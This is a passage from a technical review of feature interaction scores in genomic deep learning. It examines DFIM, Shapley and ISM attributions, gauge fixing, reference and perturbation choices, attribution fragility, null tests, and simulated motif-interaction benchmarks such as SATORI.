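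The two methods give different results when three or more features interact. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a network that recognises a study room. A book adds 3 to the output, and a book, desk and lamp together add another 2. ISM gives the book the full amount of both effects, for a total of 5. Shapley values give it the full 3 but only a third of the joint effect, for a total of about 3.67. If we remove the lamp, the book's attribution drops to 3 with both ISM and Shapley values, so the score is 2 with ISM and about 0.67 with Shapley values. The SHAP interaction value for the book and the lamp is 0.5.

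More generally, Deng and colleagues prove that ISM gives every member of an interacting group the whole joint effect, while Shapley values divide it equally. From this we can work out how much of a group's joint effect goes into the score of any pair within it:

| Features in the group | DFIM with ISM | DFIM with Shapley values | SHAP interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
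| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

SHAP gives less weight to larger groups because it fixes the source as either present or absent and then averages over the other features. DFIM starts from an ordinary attribution map, which averages over the source as well.

DFIM scores and SHAP interaction values can even differ in sign. Suppose two features together add 7 to the output, but adding a third takes away 12. With Shapley values, the DFIM score for the first two is 7/2 − 12/3 = −0.5, while the SHAP interaction value is 7/2 − 12/4 = +0.5. Neither is close to the second difference, which is 7 when the third feature is absent and −5 when it is present. Someone studying a sequence that contains all three features probably wants −5, which only the ISM-based score provides.

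So the claim is a good description of what happens with pairs, and a poor guide when larger groups matter.

### What a pairwise map leaves open

In the study-room example, the map shows an interaction between each pair of the three objects. But a book and a lamp have no joint effect unless there is also a desk. Nothing in the map distinguishes this three-way interaction from three separate pairwise ones.

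Two more networks make the problem clearer. One outputs 1 only when three features are all present. The other outputs 1 when all three are present or all three are absent. In the first, the whole effect is a three-way interaction. The second has no three-way interaction at all, since we can write it as

$$1-(x_1+x_2+x_3)+(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3).$$

If we start from a sequence with all three features and use ISM, every attribution and every score is 1 in both networks, because the networks differ only when all three features are absent and computing a pairwise map removes at most two. With Shapley values the scores differ (1/3 for the first network and 1/2 for the second), but we couldn't tell from these numbers which network had the three-way interaction.

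To test for one, we can calculate the Harsanyi dividend, which extends SEAM's three-motif formula to groups of any size. For a group $S$ it is

$$H(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(T),$$

where $f(T)$ is the output when only the features in $T$ are present. For three features, this gives 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. The other features in the sequence can stay in place if we want the answer for that particular context.

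DFIM can do something similar. We alter two sources separately and then together, and check whether the first source's effect on the target's attribution depends on the second:

$$C_t(x)-C_t(x^{-s})-C_t(x^{-u})+C_t(x^{-s,-u}).$$

With ISM, this is exactly the third difference. Ten motifs require 56 attribution maps, which is manageable. A full search over single bases would be unmanageable because a 1,000-base sequence has about 166 million triples of positions, each of which can be mutated in 27 ways.

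We also can't tell from a pairwise score how the network produces the interaction. One network might have a unit that responds only to motifs A and B together, while another has a unit that responds to any two of A, B and C. In a sequence that contains A and B but not C, the two networks can have identical outputs, gradients and interaction maps. We would have to replace B with C to find out whether a network had learned to respond to A and B specifically or to any two of the three motifs.

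Chen and colleagues raise a related problem with Diamond, which cannot separate direct interactions from what they call transitive ones. Two features, A and B, may appear to interact because each interacts with a third, C. In a model of mortality risk, for example, Diamond linked blood urea nitrogen with potassium, and they suggest that chronic kidney disease connects the two. This can't happen if the network just adds an A–C interaction to a B–C interaction, because the second difference between A and B would be zero. It could happen if the network combines the two interactions in some other way, or if the features are correlated in the training data.

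### The scale of the output

So far we have taken the choice of output as given, but it can change whether two features appear to interact. Earlier, two motifs that each added 2 to the logit looked cooperative on the probability scale when the logit started at −4, and redundant when it started at 0. If it starts at −2, the probability is 0.12 with neither motif, 0.50 with either one alone and 0.88 with both, so the second difference is zero. The apparent interaction therefore goes from positive to zero to negative as the rest of the sequence raises the starting logit.

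Features can also be additive in probability but interact in the logits. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 are additive, but the second difference of their logits is about −0.5.

The same change in attribution can appear in DFIM. In Shrikumar and colleagues' earlier example, two inputs both equal 100, and each gets an attribution of 0.25 for the probability. If we remove one, the other's attribution rises to 0.5, so the score is −0.25. For the logit, each input has an attribution of 100 whether or not the other is present, so the score is 0.

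Using the logit is a convention that fixes the output scale only for classifiers. For regression networks, Greenside and colleagues explain the predicted value, whose scale depends on how researchers prepared the training data. Suppose either of two motifs alone raises a predicted read count from 10 to 20, and both together raise it to 40. The second difference is 10 for a network that predicts counts and 0 for one that predicts their logarithms. Chen and colleagues make the same point with the product of two features, which is an interaction that disappears when we take the logarithm, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

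Some interactions don't depend on the choice of scale. If a motif raises the output when its partner is present and lowers it when the partner is absent, no increasing function of an additive score can reproduce this. So it helps to check whether the target's effect changes sign or only size. A change in size is real for the chosen output, but it may disappear on another reasonable scale.

### Why the additive part depends on a convention

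Even with a fixed scale, there are different ways to divide a network's behaviour into separate effects and interactions. We can describe the network that requires both features in at least three ways:

- **Starting from neither feature.** The output is 0, adding either feature does nothing, and adding both contributes an interaction of 1.
- **Starting from both features.** The output is 1, and removing either one subtracts 1. Removing both would subtract 2, so we need an interaction of +1 to get back to 0.
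- **Starting from the average of all four inputs.** The output is 0.25. Each feature adds 0.25 if present and subtracts 0.25 if absent. The interaction adds 0.25 when the features are both present or both absent, and subtracts 0.25 otherwise.

All three descriptions give the right output for every input, but depending on the description, the separate effect of a feature is 0, 1 or 0.25, and the interaction term is 1 or 0.25. The second difference is 1 in all three, because it combines the interaction terms for all four inputs.

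This freedom, which we saw in SQUID's surrogates, exists in any model with a parameter for every base at every position. *GaugeFixer*, which presents software for handling it, gives an example with one position and two letters, A and B, whose outputs are 0 and 2. We can produce these outputs with a constant of 0 and effects of 0 and 2, or with a constant of 1 and effects of −1 and +1.

To fix the gauge, we need rules that leave only one possible set of parameters. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out a family of such rules in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*. In the wild-type gauge, parameters describe changes from one chosen sequence, while in the zero-sum gauge they describe departures from the average over all possible sequences. Between these extremes, we can average over any set of sequences, as long as we choose the bases at each position independently. Their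 formula implies that 34,750 of the 79,601 parameters in a pairwise model of 100 bases are redundant.

A model of GB1, a protein domain that binds antibodies, shows why the choice of gauge matters. The model describes how combinations of amino acids at four positions affect binding, on a scale where each unit is a doubling. In the zero-sum gauge, the natural sequence scores 4.47 above the average, and almost half of this comes from interactions. A second gauge averages only over a group of strong binders with particular amino acids at positions 41 and 54. In this gauge, mutating position 41 lowers the score by 3.39 on average, mutating position 54 lowers it by 3.75, and the interaction between the two mutations is +2.85. Either mutation alone destroys most of the binding, so adding the other has little further effect. Both gauges give identical predictions, but this pattern is much easier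 to see in the second.

DFIM also involves a choice of gauge. If ISM is the attribution method and the replacement bases are fixed, the scores are exactly the pairwise parameters in the wild-type gauge, with the original sequence as the wild type. They describe interactions near that sequence and may differ greatly from the average interaction over random sequences.

The problem is worse for gradient-based scores. Suppose the gradients for A, C, G and T at the target are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and altering the source changes them to 2, 1, 1 and 1. If the target is an A, gradient times input gives an interaction score of −1. But all four gradients rose by the same amount, so the gradient for A still exceeds the others by 1. Since every position in a real sequence has exactly one base, the shared rise has no bearing on the effect of mutating the target.

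Subtracting the average of the four gradients removes this error. The target's attribution is then 0.75 both times, and the score is 0. DeepLIFT makes an equivalent correction if the reference has average base frequencies and we sum the contributions of all four entries at each position. Shrikumar and colleagues used the same reference for gradient times input in their DNA tests, which also removes the error.

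Nagai and colleagues warn that an apparent interaction may be a combination of additive effects, and recommend gauge fixing or Diamond to distinguish the two. Gauge fixing does this well for a model with explicit interaction terms, such as a SQUID surrogate. Posfai and colleagues restrict their rules to models that are linear in their parameters, so the rules don't apply directly to the internal weights of a deep network. A fitted output curve adds freedoms that these rules don't remove. Gauge fixing never changes a prediction, so it can't determine which output scale to use or which sequences to average over.

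## How far the map depends on the perturbation and the reference

A feature interaction score also depends on what we choose to put in place of the source and which reference we choose. Suppose a target has an attribution of 2.0 in the original sequence, and the three possible mutations at the source change it to 1.8, 0.5 and −1.0. The scores are 0.2, 1.5 and 3.0. DFIM records the maximum, 3.0, while the mean is about 1.6. Someone who tried only the first mutation would probably conclude that the two bases don't interact.

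### Ways to alter a source

The perturbation is easy to choose for a genetic variant. If some people have a G where others have an A, we should change the A to a G and ignore the other two possible mutations. But usually we want to know what happens when the source feature is absent. DNA has no blank letter, so every way of removing a feature puts something else in its place.

| Change to the source | Maps per source | Main weakness |
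|---|---|---|
| One mutation | 1 | It may do very little, or make something new |
| Largest score of three mutations | 3 | One unusual mutation decides the result |
| Mean score of three mutations | 3 | Mutations that do little dilute the score |
| Background frequencies | 1 | The network has never seen fractional bases |
| Shuffled letters | Many | Short motifs have few possible arrangements |
| Random bases | Many | Each replacement may add a new feature |

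The maximum is biased upwards when attributions are noisy. Suppose all three mutations have the same true effect on the target, and the target's attribution in each mutant map has a random error with standard deviation σ. The largest of the three scores will then exceed the true score by about 0.85σ on average. In the significance test, if we fit the null curve to scores from single mutations but test the largest of three, about 14% of pairs with no interaction will pass a 5% threshold, assuming the three scores vary independently.

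Random replacement has a small bias in the other direction. A random base matches the original about a quarter of the time, so the average score in the example would be about 1.2 instead of 1.6. This hardly matters for a whole motif, because seven random bases match a given motif only once in 16,384 tries.

Shuffling can leave a short motif unchanged. Many researchers shuffle DNA in a way that preserves its dinucleotide counts, but the only arrangement of the Cbf1 core, CACGTG, with the right counts is the original. The AP-1 site TGAGTCA has three, including the original. Shuffling a wider window solves this problem. In one example from *Tangermeme*, which describes a software toolkit for experiments on DNA networks, Schreiber (2026) shuffles 45 bases around a ten-letter motif in each of 100 random sequences, then averages the predictions or attributions over all 100. In a genomic sequence,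 however, a 45-base window could easily contain part of another motif, and shuffling it would alter two sources at once.

### New motifs and half-broken ones

A mutation that breaks one motif can also create another. In a fruit fly enhancer, Seitz and colleagues found a single mutation that turned an activating AP-1 site into a binding site for the repressor TTK and drastically lowered the predicted activity.

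This could produce a false interaction in a DFIM. Suppose an AP-1 site adds 2 to the output and a neighbouring motif adds 3, with no interaction between them. If a mutation only breaks the AP-1 site, the neighbour's attribution stays at 3 and the score is 0. But if the mutation also creates a repressor site that halves the neighbour's contribution, the neighbour's attribution drops to 1.5 and the score is 1.5. Taking the maximum selects this second mutation, so the map shows an interaction between AP-1 and its neighbour. The interaction is really between the neighbour and the repressor site, which the original sequence doesn't have.

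Near-misses of this kind are common in DNA. A random 1,000-base sequence has on average 1.3 places where one mutation would complete a given seven-letter motif. If a network recognises 100 such motifs, about 130 of the 3,000 single mutants (only about 4%) will contain a new one, but taking the maximum over mutations tends to select these mutants. The mutation in our first example that changed the target's attribution to −1.0 is therefore worth checking. It made a base that had raised the output appear to lower it, a larger change than we would expect from losing a helpful partner.

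The opposite problem is a mutation that leaves the source working. The middle letter of the AP-1 motif can be C or G, so changing TGACTCA to TGAGTCA leaves a working site. Other mutations weaken a motif without destroying it. Seitz and colleagues found several in the core of the Ohler1 motif that tuned the predicted activity over a range of values. They also found a pair of mutations that moved an AP-1 site three bases to the right but kept the activity about the same. If a replacement did this, a strong interaction could get a score near zero.

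A low score can therefore mean that the features don't interact or that we barely altered the source. To tell these apart, we can check how far the source motif's own attribution fell. If it only dropped from 2.0 to 1.8, a score of zero for the target is weak evidence that the features don't interact.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Greenside and colleagues' background frequencies avoid both problems, because a column of 0.27, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.27 doesn't specify a particular base. But no such column appeared in the training data, so nothing in that data determined how the network should respond to one.

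Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum before the ReLU, so its sum for the background column equals its average sum over random bases. Suppose a unit's sum is 4 for a quarter of the possible replacements and −2 for the rest. The average is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. With real random bases, the ReLU outputs 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. In general, the average of the ReLU's outputs is never lower than its output for the average input. An erased motif therefore activates the first layer less than random DNA does on average, and later layers receive unusually low activations from that stretch of sequence.

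Whether this changes the interaction scores depends on the network. We can test this by replacing the motif with many random sequences and comparing the average target attribution with the attribution obtained using background frequencies. Some networks are trained on fractional columns. Seitz and colleagues applied SEAM to one of them, CLIPNET, whose training data include people with two different bases at the same position, one on each copy of the chromosome. The input column for such a position contains both bases.

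Replacing a motif with real bases reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Nagai and colleagues describe a continuum from single-letter variants through rearranged motifs to fully synthetic DNA, with each step further from the network's training data. Fully random sequences are mostly inactive in mammalian cells, so experiments on a random background also start from unusually low activity. Nagai and colleagues warn that a misleading result may come from the network generalising poorly rather than from the interpretation method. Averaging over 100 replacements doesn't help if the network's errors are the same on all of them.

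### When the reference moves

DeepLIFT's attributions measure a difference from a reference, so changing the reference changes the attributions. Consider an additive model in which an A at the target has a weight of 3 and the other bases have a weight of 0. If the reference value for A is 0.2, the attribution is 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4. If the reference value is 0.3, the attribution is 2.1. If we use the first reference for the original sequence and the second for the mutant, the score is 0.3 even though the model has no interactions.

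This can easily happen with shuffled references. The *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* in SHAP's documentation makes references by shuffling the sequence being explained, so the original and the mutant get different sets. If two of ten shuffled copies of the original have an A at the target position, but three of ten shuffled copies of the mutant do, the reference value changes from 0.2 to 0.3.

The random variation is large compared with the effect of a change in composition. With a 25% chance of an A at each position and ten references, the standard deviation is 0.14 for the reference value and therefore 0.41 for the attribution. The difference between two maps with independent references has a standard deviation of 0.58, which falls to 0.18 with 100 references. The change in composition from mutating one base in a 200-base sequence would shift the attribution by only 0.015.

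The solution is to shuffle the original once and use the same references for every mutant. In the additive model, every target's score is then exactly zero. The scores for one mutation also still sum to its effect on the output. If the reference changes from $r$ to $r'$, the sum becomes

$$\big[f(x)-f(x^{s\to\gamma})\big]+\big[f(r')-f(r)\big],$$

and the second bracket has nothing to do with the mutation.

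Even when the reference is held fixed, the choice of reference affects the size of the interaction score. The earlier network $2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1.5)$ requires both features. If the reference contains neither, the DeepLIFT score is 0.5. If the reference contains the source but not the target, DeepLIFT assigns the target the full output of 1 in the original sequence and 0 after we remove the source. The score is then 1, because the source in the original sequence matches the reference and so gets none of the credit. Both references are valid, but we can't compare scores between studies that use different ones.

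There is no agreed way to choose a reference. The Kundaje Lab, which maintains the DeepLIFT code, calls finding the best one "still an open problem". Nair and colleagues point out that researchers have chosen references ad hoc, whereas ISM needs none. Gradient times input also needs no explicit reference, but it has another source of error in how networks process one-hot DNA.

### How stable are the attributions?

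The best-known evidence that attributions can be unstable comes from images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by a small fixed amount. The network's classifications did not change, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether they measured importance with gradients, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients.

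They also searched for the changes that would most disrupt the attributions. In one photograph of a truck, these changes moved the attributions to a cloud above it, but the network still recognised the truck.

It would be easy to conclude that the attribution methods are broken, but Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fragility is in the network. Their explanation uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. If $H$ is the Hessian and $\delta$ is a small change in the input, then

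$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta.$$

In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the gradients stay the same. In a nonlinear network they change because the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and DFIM measures this same dependence. So a fragile attribution map can accurately describe a network with many small interactions. For a biologist, this fragility is hardly better than measurement error, because most of those interactions probably have no counterpart in a cell.

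The danger is in some ways smaller for DNA than for photographs. The random changes to the photographs affected every pixel, while a mutation alters one position in a long sequence. Those changes also left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact and disturbed small patches within them, which is a reason to trust scores summed over motifs more than scores for single bases. But a mutation replaces one letter entirely with another, and examining thousands of mutations and keeping the largest scores is a mild version of the search that moved attention to the cloud.

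In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) identified a source of noise specific to inputs like DNA. The four entries in every one-hot column sum to 1, so all real sequences lie on a flat surface within the larger space of possible inputs. Training determines how the network behaves near the real sequences on this surface, but constrains little how the output changes in directions that leave it. The gradient includes those directions too, so it can add noise to the attributions.

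In networks trained on synthetic sequences, the angle between the gradient and the surface was above 30° at 20–40% of positions and above 60° at 5–15%. At 60°, the meaningless part of the gradient is 1.7 times as large as the meaningful part. Networks trained on ChIP-seq data gave similar results.

The correction from the end of the previous section subtracts the average of the four gradients at each position, which removes their meaningless part. In tests with known motifs, it consistently improved attribution maps from gradients, Integrated Gradients and two related methods. Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying it, but they warn that it doesn't fix other kinds of noise. Many of the large angles occur at positions with low attributions, where the correction makes little visible difference. ISM doesn't need the correction because it only evaluates real sequences.

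Background-frequency columns also sum to 1, so they lie on the surface, but in the middle, whereas real bases are at the corners. The correction therefore doesn't make a network's response to these columns reliable.

Schreiber found that common implementations of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP can, without warning, return attributions that look normal but are wrong. This can happen if the network has a nonlinear operation that the code doesn't recognise, or if the network reuses an activation unit. We can detect the problem from the convergence delta, the difference between the sum of the attributions and $f(x)-f(r)$, which should be zero apart from rounding error. DFIM users should check it for the mutants as well as the original.

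The most general problem is that training rewards accurate predictions, not smooth behaviour between similar sequences. Nagai and colleagues explain that a network can fit noise in its training data and still predict well on held-out sequences, even though its gradients vary erratically from one sequence to the next. An accurate network can therefore produce unstable interaction scores.

### What agreement between methods can tell us

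Greenside and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and gradients agreed both in their simulation and in a comparison of variants that alter protein binding with variants that don't. This is good evidence against errors that affect only one of the methods, such as those from a badly chosen DeepLIFT reference. But a mutation that created a new motif would have caused errors in both methods.

Seitz and colleagues also varied SEAM's mutation rate, library size, number of clusters, clustering algorithm and attribution method, and their findings held. They computed attributions with gradients, smoothed gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and ISM, and centred every map by subtracting the average at each position.

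SEAM's stability supports averaging over many altered sequences, but it is little evidence that a DFIM score, which compares only two maps, is equally robust. With 100,000 maps in 200 clusters, an average SEAM cluster contains 500 maps, and averaging them reduces independent errors about 22-fold. A feature interaction score subtracts one map from another, which increases independent errors by about 40%.

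Using SEAM, Seitz and colleagues also found a diffuse background signal in the attribution map, besides the motifs, that barely changed when the sequence was mutated. It was nearly identical across attribution methods and very similar in networks trained on two different accessibility assays. If this background is the same before and after we alter the source, it cancels out of the interaction score. However, the whole background can grow or shrink from one cluster to another. If a mutation makes it 10% weaker, every base that contributes to it gets a small score. A faint stripe across the whole map could therefore reflect a change in the background's overall strength rather than hundreds of separate interactions.

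### Why shuffled DNA is a weak null

DFIM's significance test compares each score with scores from shuffled sequences, so it tests whether the score is larger than we would expect in DNA with almost no motifs. We usually need to know whether the score is larger than we would expect from two strong motifs whose effects merely add, which this test doesn't show.

Suppose attribution errors are about 5% of the attribution. In shuffled DNA, where a typical attribution might be 0.1, the errors are about 0.005. For a strong feature with an attribution of 2.0, they are about 0.1, or 20 times as large. Compared with the errors in shuffled DNA, an ordinary error in a strong feature's attribution would look highly significant, even if the feature interacts with nothing.

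The same thing happens if the network's output depends nonlinearly on a sequence's total strength, as in the earlier example where every pair of three identical sites appeared to cooperate. Shuffled sequences would have outputs near 0, where losing a feature changes the output very little, so we could not use them to estimate how large a score this nonlinearity produces in an active sequence.

We would also need to compute the null scores over stretches of the same length as the features. A motif score sums changes over about ten bases, so its standard deviation is about three times that of a single base if the errors are independent, and about ten times if they are perfectly correlated.

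Assuming that the null scores follow a bell curve adds another risk, because their distribution may have heavier tails. For a single real interaction among 3 million scores, the threshold worked out earlier is 5.6 standard deviations from the centre. If the null scores follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, about 0.08% of them will be that far out. That is roughly 2,400 false positives, when fewer than one would be expected under the bell curve. Heavy tails seem plausible here, since most pairs of bases barely affect each other and a few affect each other a lot.

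Jabeen and Ben-Hur use a more demanding comparison in their simulations of SATORI. The interacting motifs are 8 to 15 bases apart in the positive sequences. The negative sequences contain one to three motifs from the same pool, at least 40 bases apart. They compare attention values in the two groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses ranks and doesn't assume a normal distribution. Both groups contain strong motifs, so motif strength alone can't explain a difference in attention. They had no such negative group for their real data on accessibility in many cell types, so they used shuffled sequences instead.

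We could do something similar with DFIM by inserting the same two motifs far apart in the same background and using their new score as a null. If the network has also learned a long-range interaction, the null scores will be too large and the test will miss some real interactions, but that is probably better than accepting every pair of strong motifs.

One could also compare each pair with other pairs whose attributions are about as large, which resembles Diamond's approach. Chen and colleagues developed Diamond partly because they knew of no method that gave meaningful p-values for interactions in deep networks. Until such a method exists, it seems sensible to use DFIM's p-values to rank candidates, not to estimate the probability that an interaction is false.

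### Checks worth running

Some precautions take almost no extra work. We should use the same references for the original and every mutant, centre the gradients, check the convergence deltas, and keep all three signed scores for each pair of bases. When one mutation accounts for most of the maximum, we can scan the mutant against a motif database to see whether the mutation created a new binding site.

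We can estimate the noise from the references by computing the original map twice, with two independent sets of shuffled copies. In the additive model with ten references, the two attributions of the target would typically differ by about 0.6, so a score of 0.5 could be just noise unless we had fixed the references. If a score is still uncertain after we fix them, we can recompute it with a second fixed set.

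For a pair of motifs, we should replace the source motif with each of 100 random sequences as well as with background frequencies. The median score across the random sequences is safer than the mean, because a few of them may create new motifs. If the median is near zero but the background frequencies give a large score, the network is probably reacting to the fractional bases. We should also confirm that most of the replacements removed the source motif's attribution.

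The most informative check is to compute the second difference directly from the outputs, using the same replacements. This calculation uses neither the reference nor the attribution method. With 100 replacements, it takes about 300 runs, or less than a tenth of a second on the small network timed earlier. If the second difference is near zero across these replacements, we should drop the pair, however small its p-value.

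## Do the maps recover interactions that were put there?

Nobody knows all the interactions in a real stretch of regulatory DNA, so researchers test interaction methods on simulated sequences. They implant motifs in random DNA, label each sequence by a rule that depends on pairs of motifs, and train a network to predict the labels. Then they check whether the method finds the pairs in the rule.

### The ELF1 and SIX5 simulation

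Greenside and colleagues generated 60,000 random sequences of 200 bases and divided them into three equal sets. They implanted one or two copies of the motif for the transcription factor ELF1 in the first set, did the same with the motif for another factor, SIX5, in the second, and implanted both motifs in the third. They labeled only the sequences with both motifs as positive. As controls, they scattered AP-1 and TAL1 motifs at random across all three sets.

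A small network with one convolutional and one dense layer classified held-out sequences with 100% accuracy. Greenside and colleagues then used DeepLIFT to compute a feature interaction score for every pair of implanted motifs in the positive sequences. Only pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 had high scores. After correction for multiple tests, the vast majority of these scores were significant compared with shuffled DNA, and no other pair of motifs had a significant score.

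This shows that DFIM can find a strong interaction between two clean motifs when given their positions. But AP-1 and TAL1 are weak controls, because they didn't affect the label. If a motif doesn't affect a network's output, its attribution stays near zero whatever else is in the sequence, so altering another motif can hardly change it. Multiplying the two motifs' attributions would also have ranked ELF1 and SIX5 first, although that measures only importance. The simulation didn't include the hard case, a pair of motifs that both affect the output but whose effects add.

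### Did the network learn the interaction?

Greenside and colleagues took the perfect accuracy as a sign that the network had learned the interaction. I don't think accuracy is enough to show this, because a network can classify these sequences perfectly even if its logit just adds the effects of the two motifs. Both of these networks give a negative logit to sequences with one motif and a positive logit to sequences with both:

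| Logit | Neither | ELF1 only | SIX5 only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive network | −15 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Interacting network | −5 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 10 |

They differ only on sequences with neither motif, and the training data had no such sequences.

Some sequences had two copies of a motif, which rules out the simplest additive network. If every copy added a fixed amount, a sequence with one copy of each motif would get the average of the logits for two ELF1 copies and two SIX5 copies. Both are negative, so their average couldn't be positive. But a network whose output depends only on whether each motif is present can still be additive.

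DFIM distinguishes the two networks in the table. With DeepLIFT and a reference that contains neither motif, the score is 0 for the additive network and 5 for the interacting one. The high scores are therefore better evidence that this particular network had learned an interaction than its accuracy is.

The same ambiguity makes a method's failures hard to judge. If a network had learned the additive version, DFIM would correctly find no interaction, and the benchmark would count this as a miss. A fairer test would compare the scores with second differences computed from the trained network's own outputs.

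Nearly all the ELF1–SIX5 pairs had significant scores, which is also a little surprising. If the network detected only whether each motif was present, and one and two copies were equally common, two thirds of the pairs would come from sequences with a second ELF1 copy. Erasing one copy should then leave SIX5's attribution unchanged. Either the network responded to extra copies, or the threshold from shuffled DNA was low enough for small changes to count as significant.

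### Reading interactions from attention

SATORI, which an earlier section compared with DFIM for speed, reads interactions from an attention layer placed soon after the network's first layer. For each position $i$, the attention layer calculates two lists of numbers, called a query $q_i$ and a key $k_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

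$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}\right)},$$

where $d$ is the length of each list. The weights in a row sum to 1. If there were three positions, with scaled matches of 3, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The layer's output at position $i$ is an average of the information from all positions, using these weights.

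Ullah and Ben-Hur treat a large weight between two motifs as a sign that they cooperate. The layer calculates several tables of weights in parallel, and they keep the largest weight for each pair of positions. They then look up which first-layer motif detectors were active at the two positions, and drop a pair of detectors if its weight never reaches about 0.1. They use a statistical test to compare the remaining weights with those from background sequences, and a program called TomTom to match each detector to a known transcription factor.

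An attention weight isn't an interaction score in the sense used so far, because it doesn't come from comparing the output with and without a feature. Two motifs may interact in a later layer with little attention between them, or the later layers may not use a pair with a large weight. In an example from Jabeen and Ben-Hur, the implanted motifs received large weights from positions all over the sequence, which suggests that the weights partly reflect which positions matter and not only which ones work together.

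Ullah and Ben-Hur tested SATORI on a larger version of the ELF1 and SIX5 simulation, with 40,000 positive and 80,000 negative sequences. The network again classified perfectly, and every significant interaction involved ELF1 and SIX5. The control motifs were again irrelevant to the label, so this test was no harder than the original. Ullah and Ben-Hur compared SATORI's top-ranked pairs with DFIM's only on real data, where the true interactions are unknown. The two methods mostly agreed.

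Other tests of attention were less favourable. In *Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics*, Ghotra, Lee and Koo (2021) trained networks of this type on synthetic sequences. Reading attention one sequence at a time produced many false interactions with every network design they used. Their alternative method, which looks for correlations between the activities of motif detectors, reliably recovered the interactions across a wide range of networks.

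### A benchmark with up to 80 pairs

Jabeen and Ben-Hur, who developed SATORI, built a much harder benchmark and tested DFIM on it. They drew 20, 25 or 30 motifs from a public database and chose 40, 60 or 80 pairs of them to interact. Each dataset has 60,000 sequences of 300 bases, half of them positive. A positive sequence contains three of the interacting pairs, with the motifs in each pair close together, while the few motifs in a negative sequence are far apart. They sampled each copy of a motif from its position weight matrix, so many copies are imperfect matches, as in real DNA.

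They grade each method by its precision, which is the share of reported pairs that are real, and its recall, which is the share of real pairs that it reports. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

If a method reports 30 pairs and 15 of them are among the 60 real ones, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.33.

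Their main change to SATORI is a training penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, which pushes each position to concentrate its attention on a few others. The penalty mostly improved precision, and in most cases recall as well. With it, SATORI outperformed DFIM whether they used the raw attention weights or applied an attribution method to those weights.

This ranking warrants caution. Jabeen and Ben-Hur ran DFIM with SATORI's own implementation. They also chose the entropy penalty strength that gave the best F1 on a separate simulated dataset. Computing F1 requires knowing the true interactions, which nobody does for a real genome. The penalty also has to be added during training, so it can't help explain an existing network.

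SATORI's absolute accuracy was also low. With 60 interacting pairs, the basic attention model had an F1 of 0.33. For comparison, here is the F1 we would get by declaring that every possible pair of motifs interacts:

| Motifs | Interacting pairs | Possible pairs | Share that interact | F1 if we report every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 190 | 21% | 0.35 |
| 25 | 60 | 300 | 20% | 0.33 |
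| 30 | 80 | 435 | 18% | 0.31 |

The comparison is a bit unfair to SATORI because it assumes that we know which motifs the researchers implanted, while SATORI had to identify them by matching its detectors to a large database. A method with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.2 would also have an F1 of about 0.33, and its short list would be far more useful than a list of all 300 pairs. Still, an F1 of 0.33 means that a method either misses most of the real pairs or reports many false ones.

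### Could the network ignore the pairs?

The low scores may be due more to the simulated data than to the interpretation methods. A positive sequence has six implanted motifs and a negative sequence has at most three, so a network could do well by counting motifs. Its logit could increase by the same amount for every motif, with no interactions. DFIM would then be right to report none, but its F1 would be zero.

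A network could also classify sequences by looking for any two motifs close together. The negative sequences never have two implanted motifs 8 to 15 bases apart, so the network doesn't need to learn which motifs go together. The positive sequences contain that information, but a short program that listed the motifs 8 to 15 bases apart could recover most of the pairs without a neural network.

One of Jabeen and Ben-Hur's results fits this explanation. Adding a recurrent layer, which passes information along the sequence, raised the area under the ROC curve for classification from 0.88 to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The F1 score for recovering interactions rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. Deeper networks also classified better but recovered the interactions slightly less well. We would expect this if a network can become more accurate without learning which motifs form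 pairs, though deeper networks may also just be harder to interpret through a single attention layer.

The networks are probably capable of learning the pairs. *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?* describes simulations of more than 1,000 sets of rules, in which most types of network could model both motifs and interactions. So one way to improve the benchmark is to make the pairs necessary. The negative sequences should have as many motifs as the positive ones, and some of the motifs in the negative sequences should be 8 to 15 bases apart without being an interacting pair.

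Some of the errors come from the step that identifies the motifs. In another simulation, with 1,500-base sequences, Jabeen and Ben-Hur loaded known motifs into the first layer instead of letting the network learn its own. Their methods then recovered the interactions more accurately, although the network classified less well. Greenside and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the motif copies they had implanted, so the two sets of results for DFIM aren't directly comparable.

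### Tests with genetic variants and with attributions alone

In *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*, van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025) independently tested DFIM using genetic variants as features instead of motifs. They simulated people's genotypes and disease status, and trained networks whose connections follow known genes or, in the simulations, groups of neighbouring variants. They then applied DFIM, Neural Interaction Detection and a method based on second derivatives, and concluded that such methods can extract several types of interaction.

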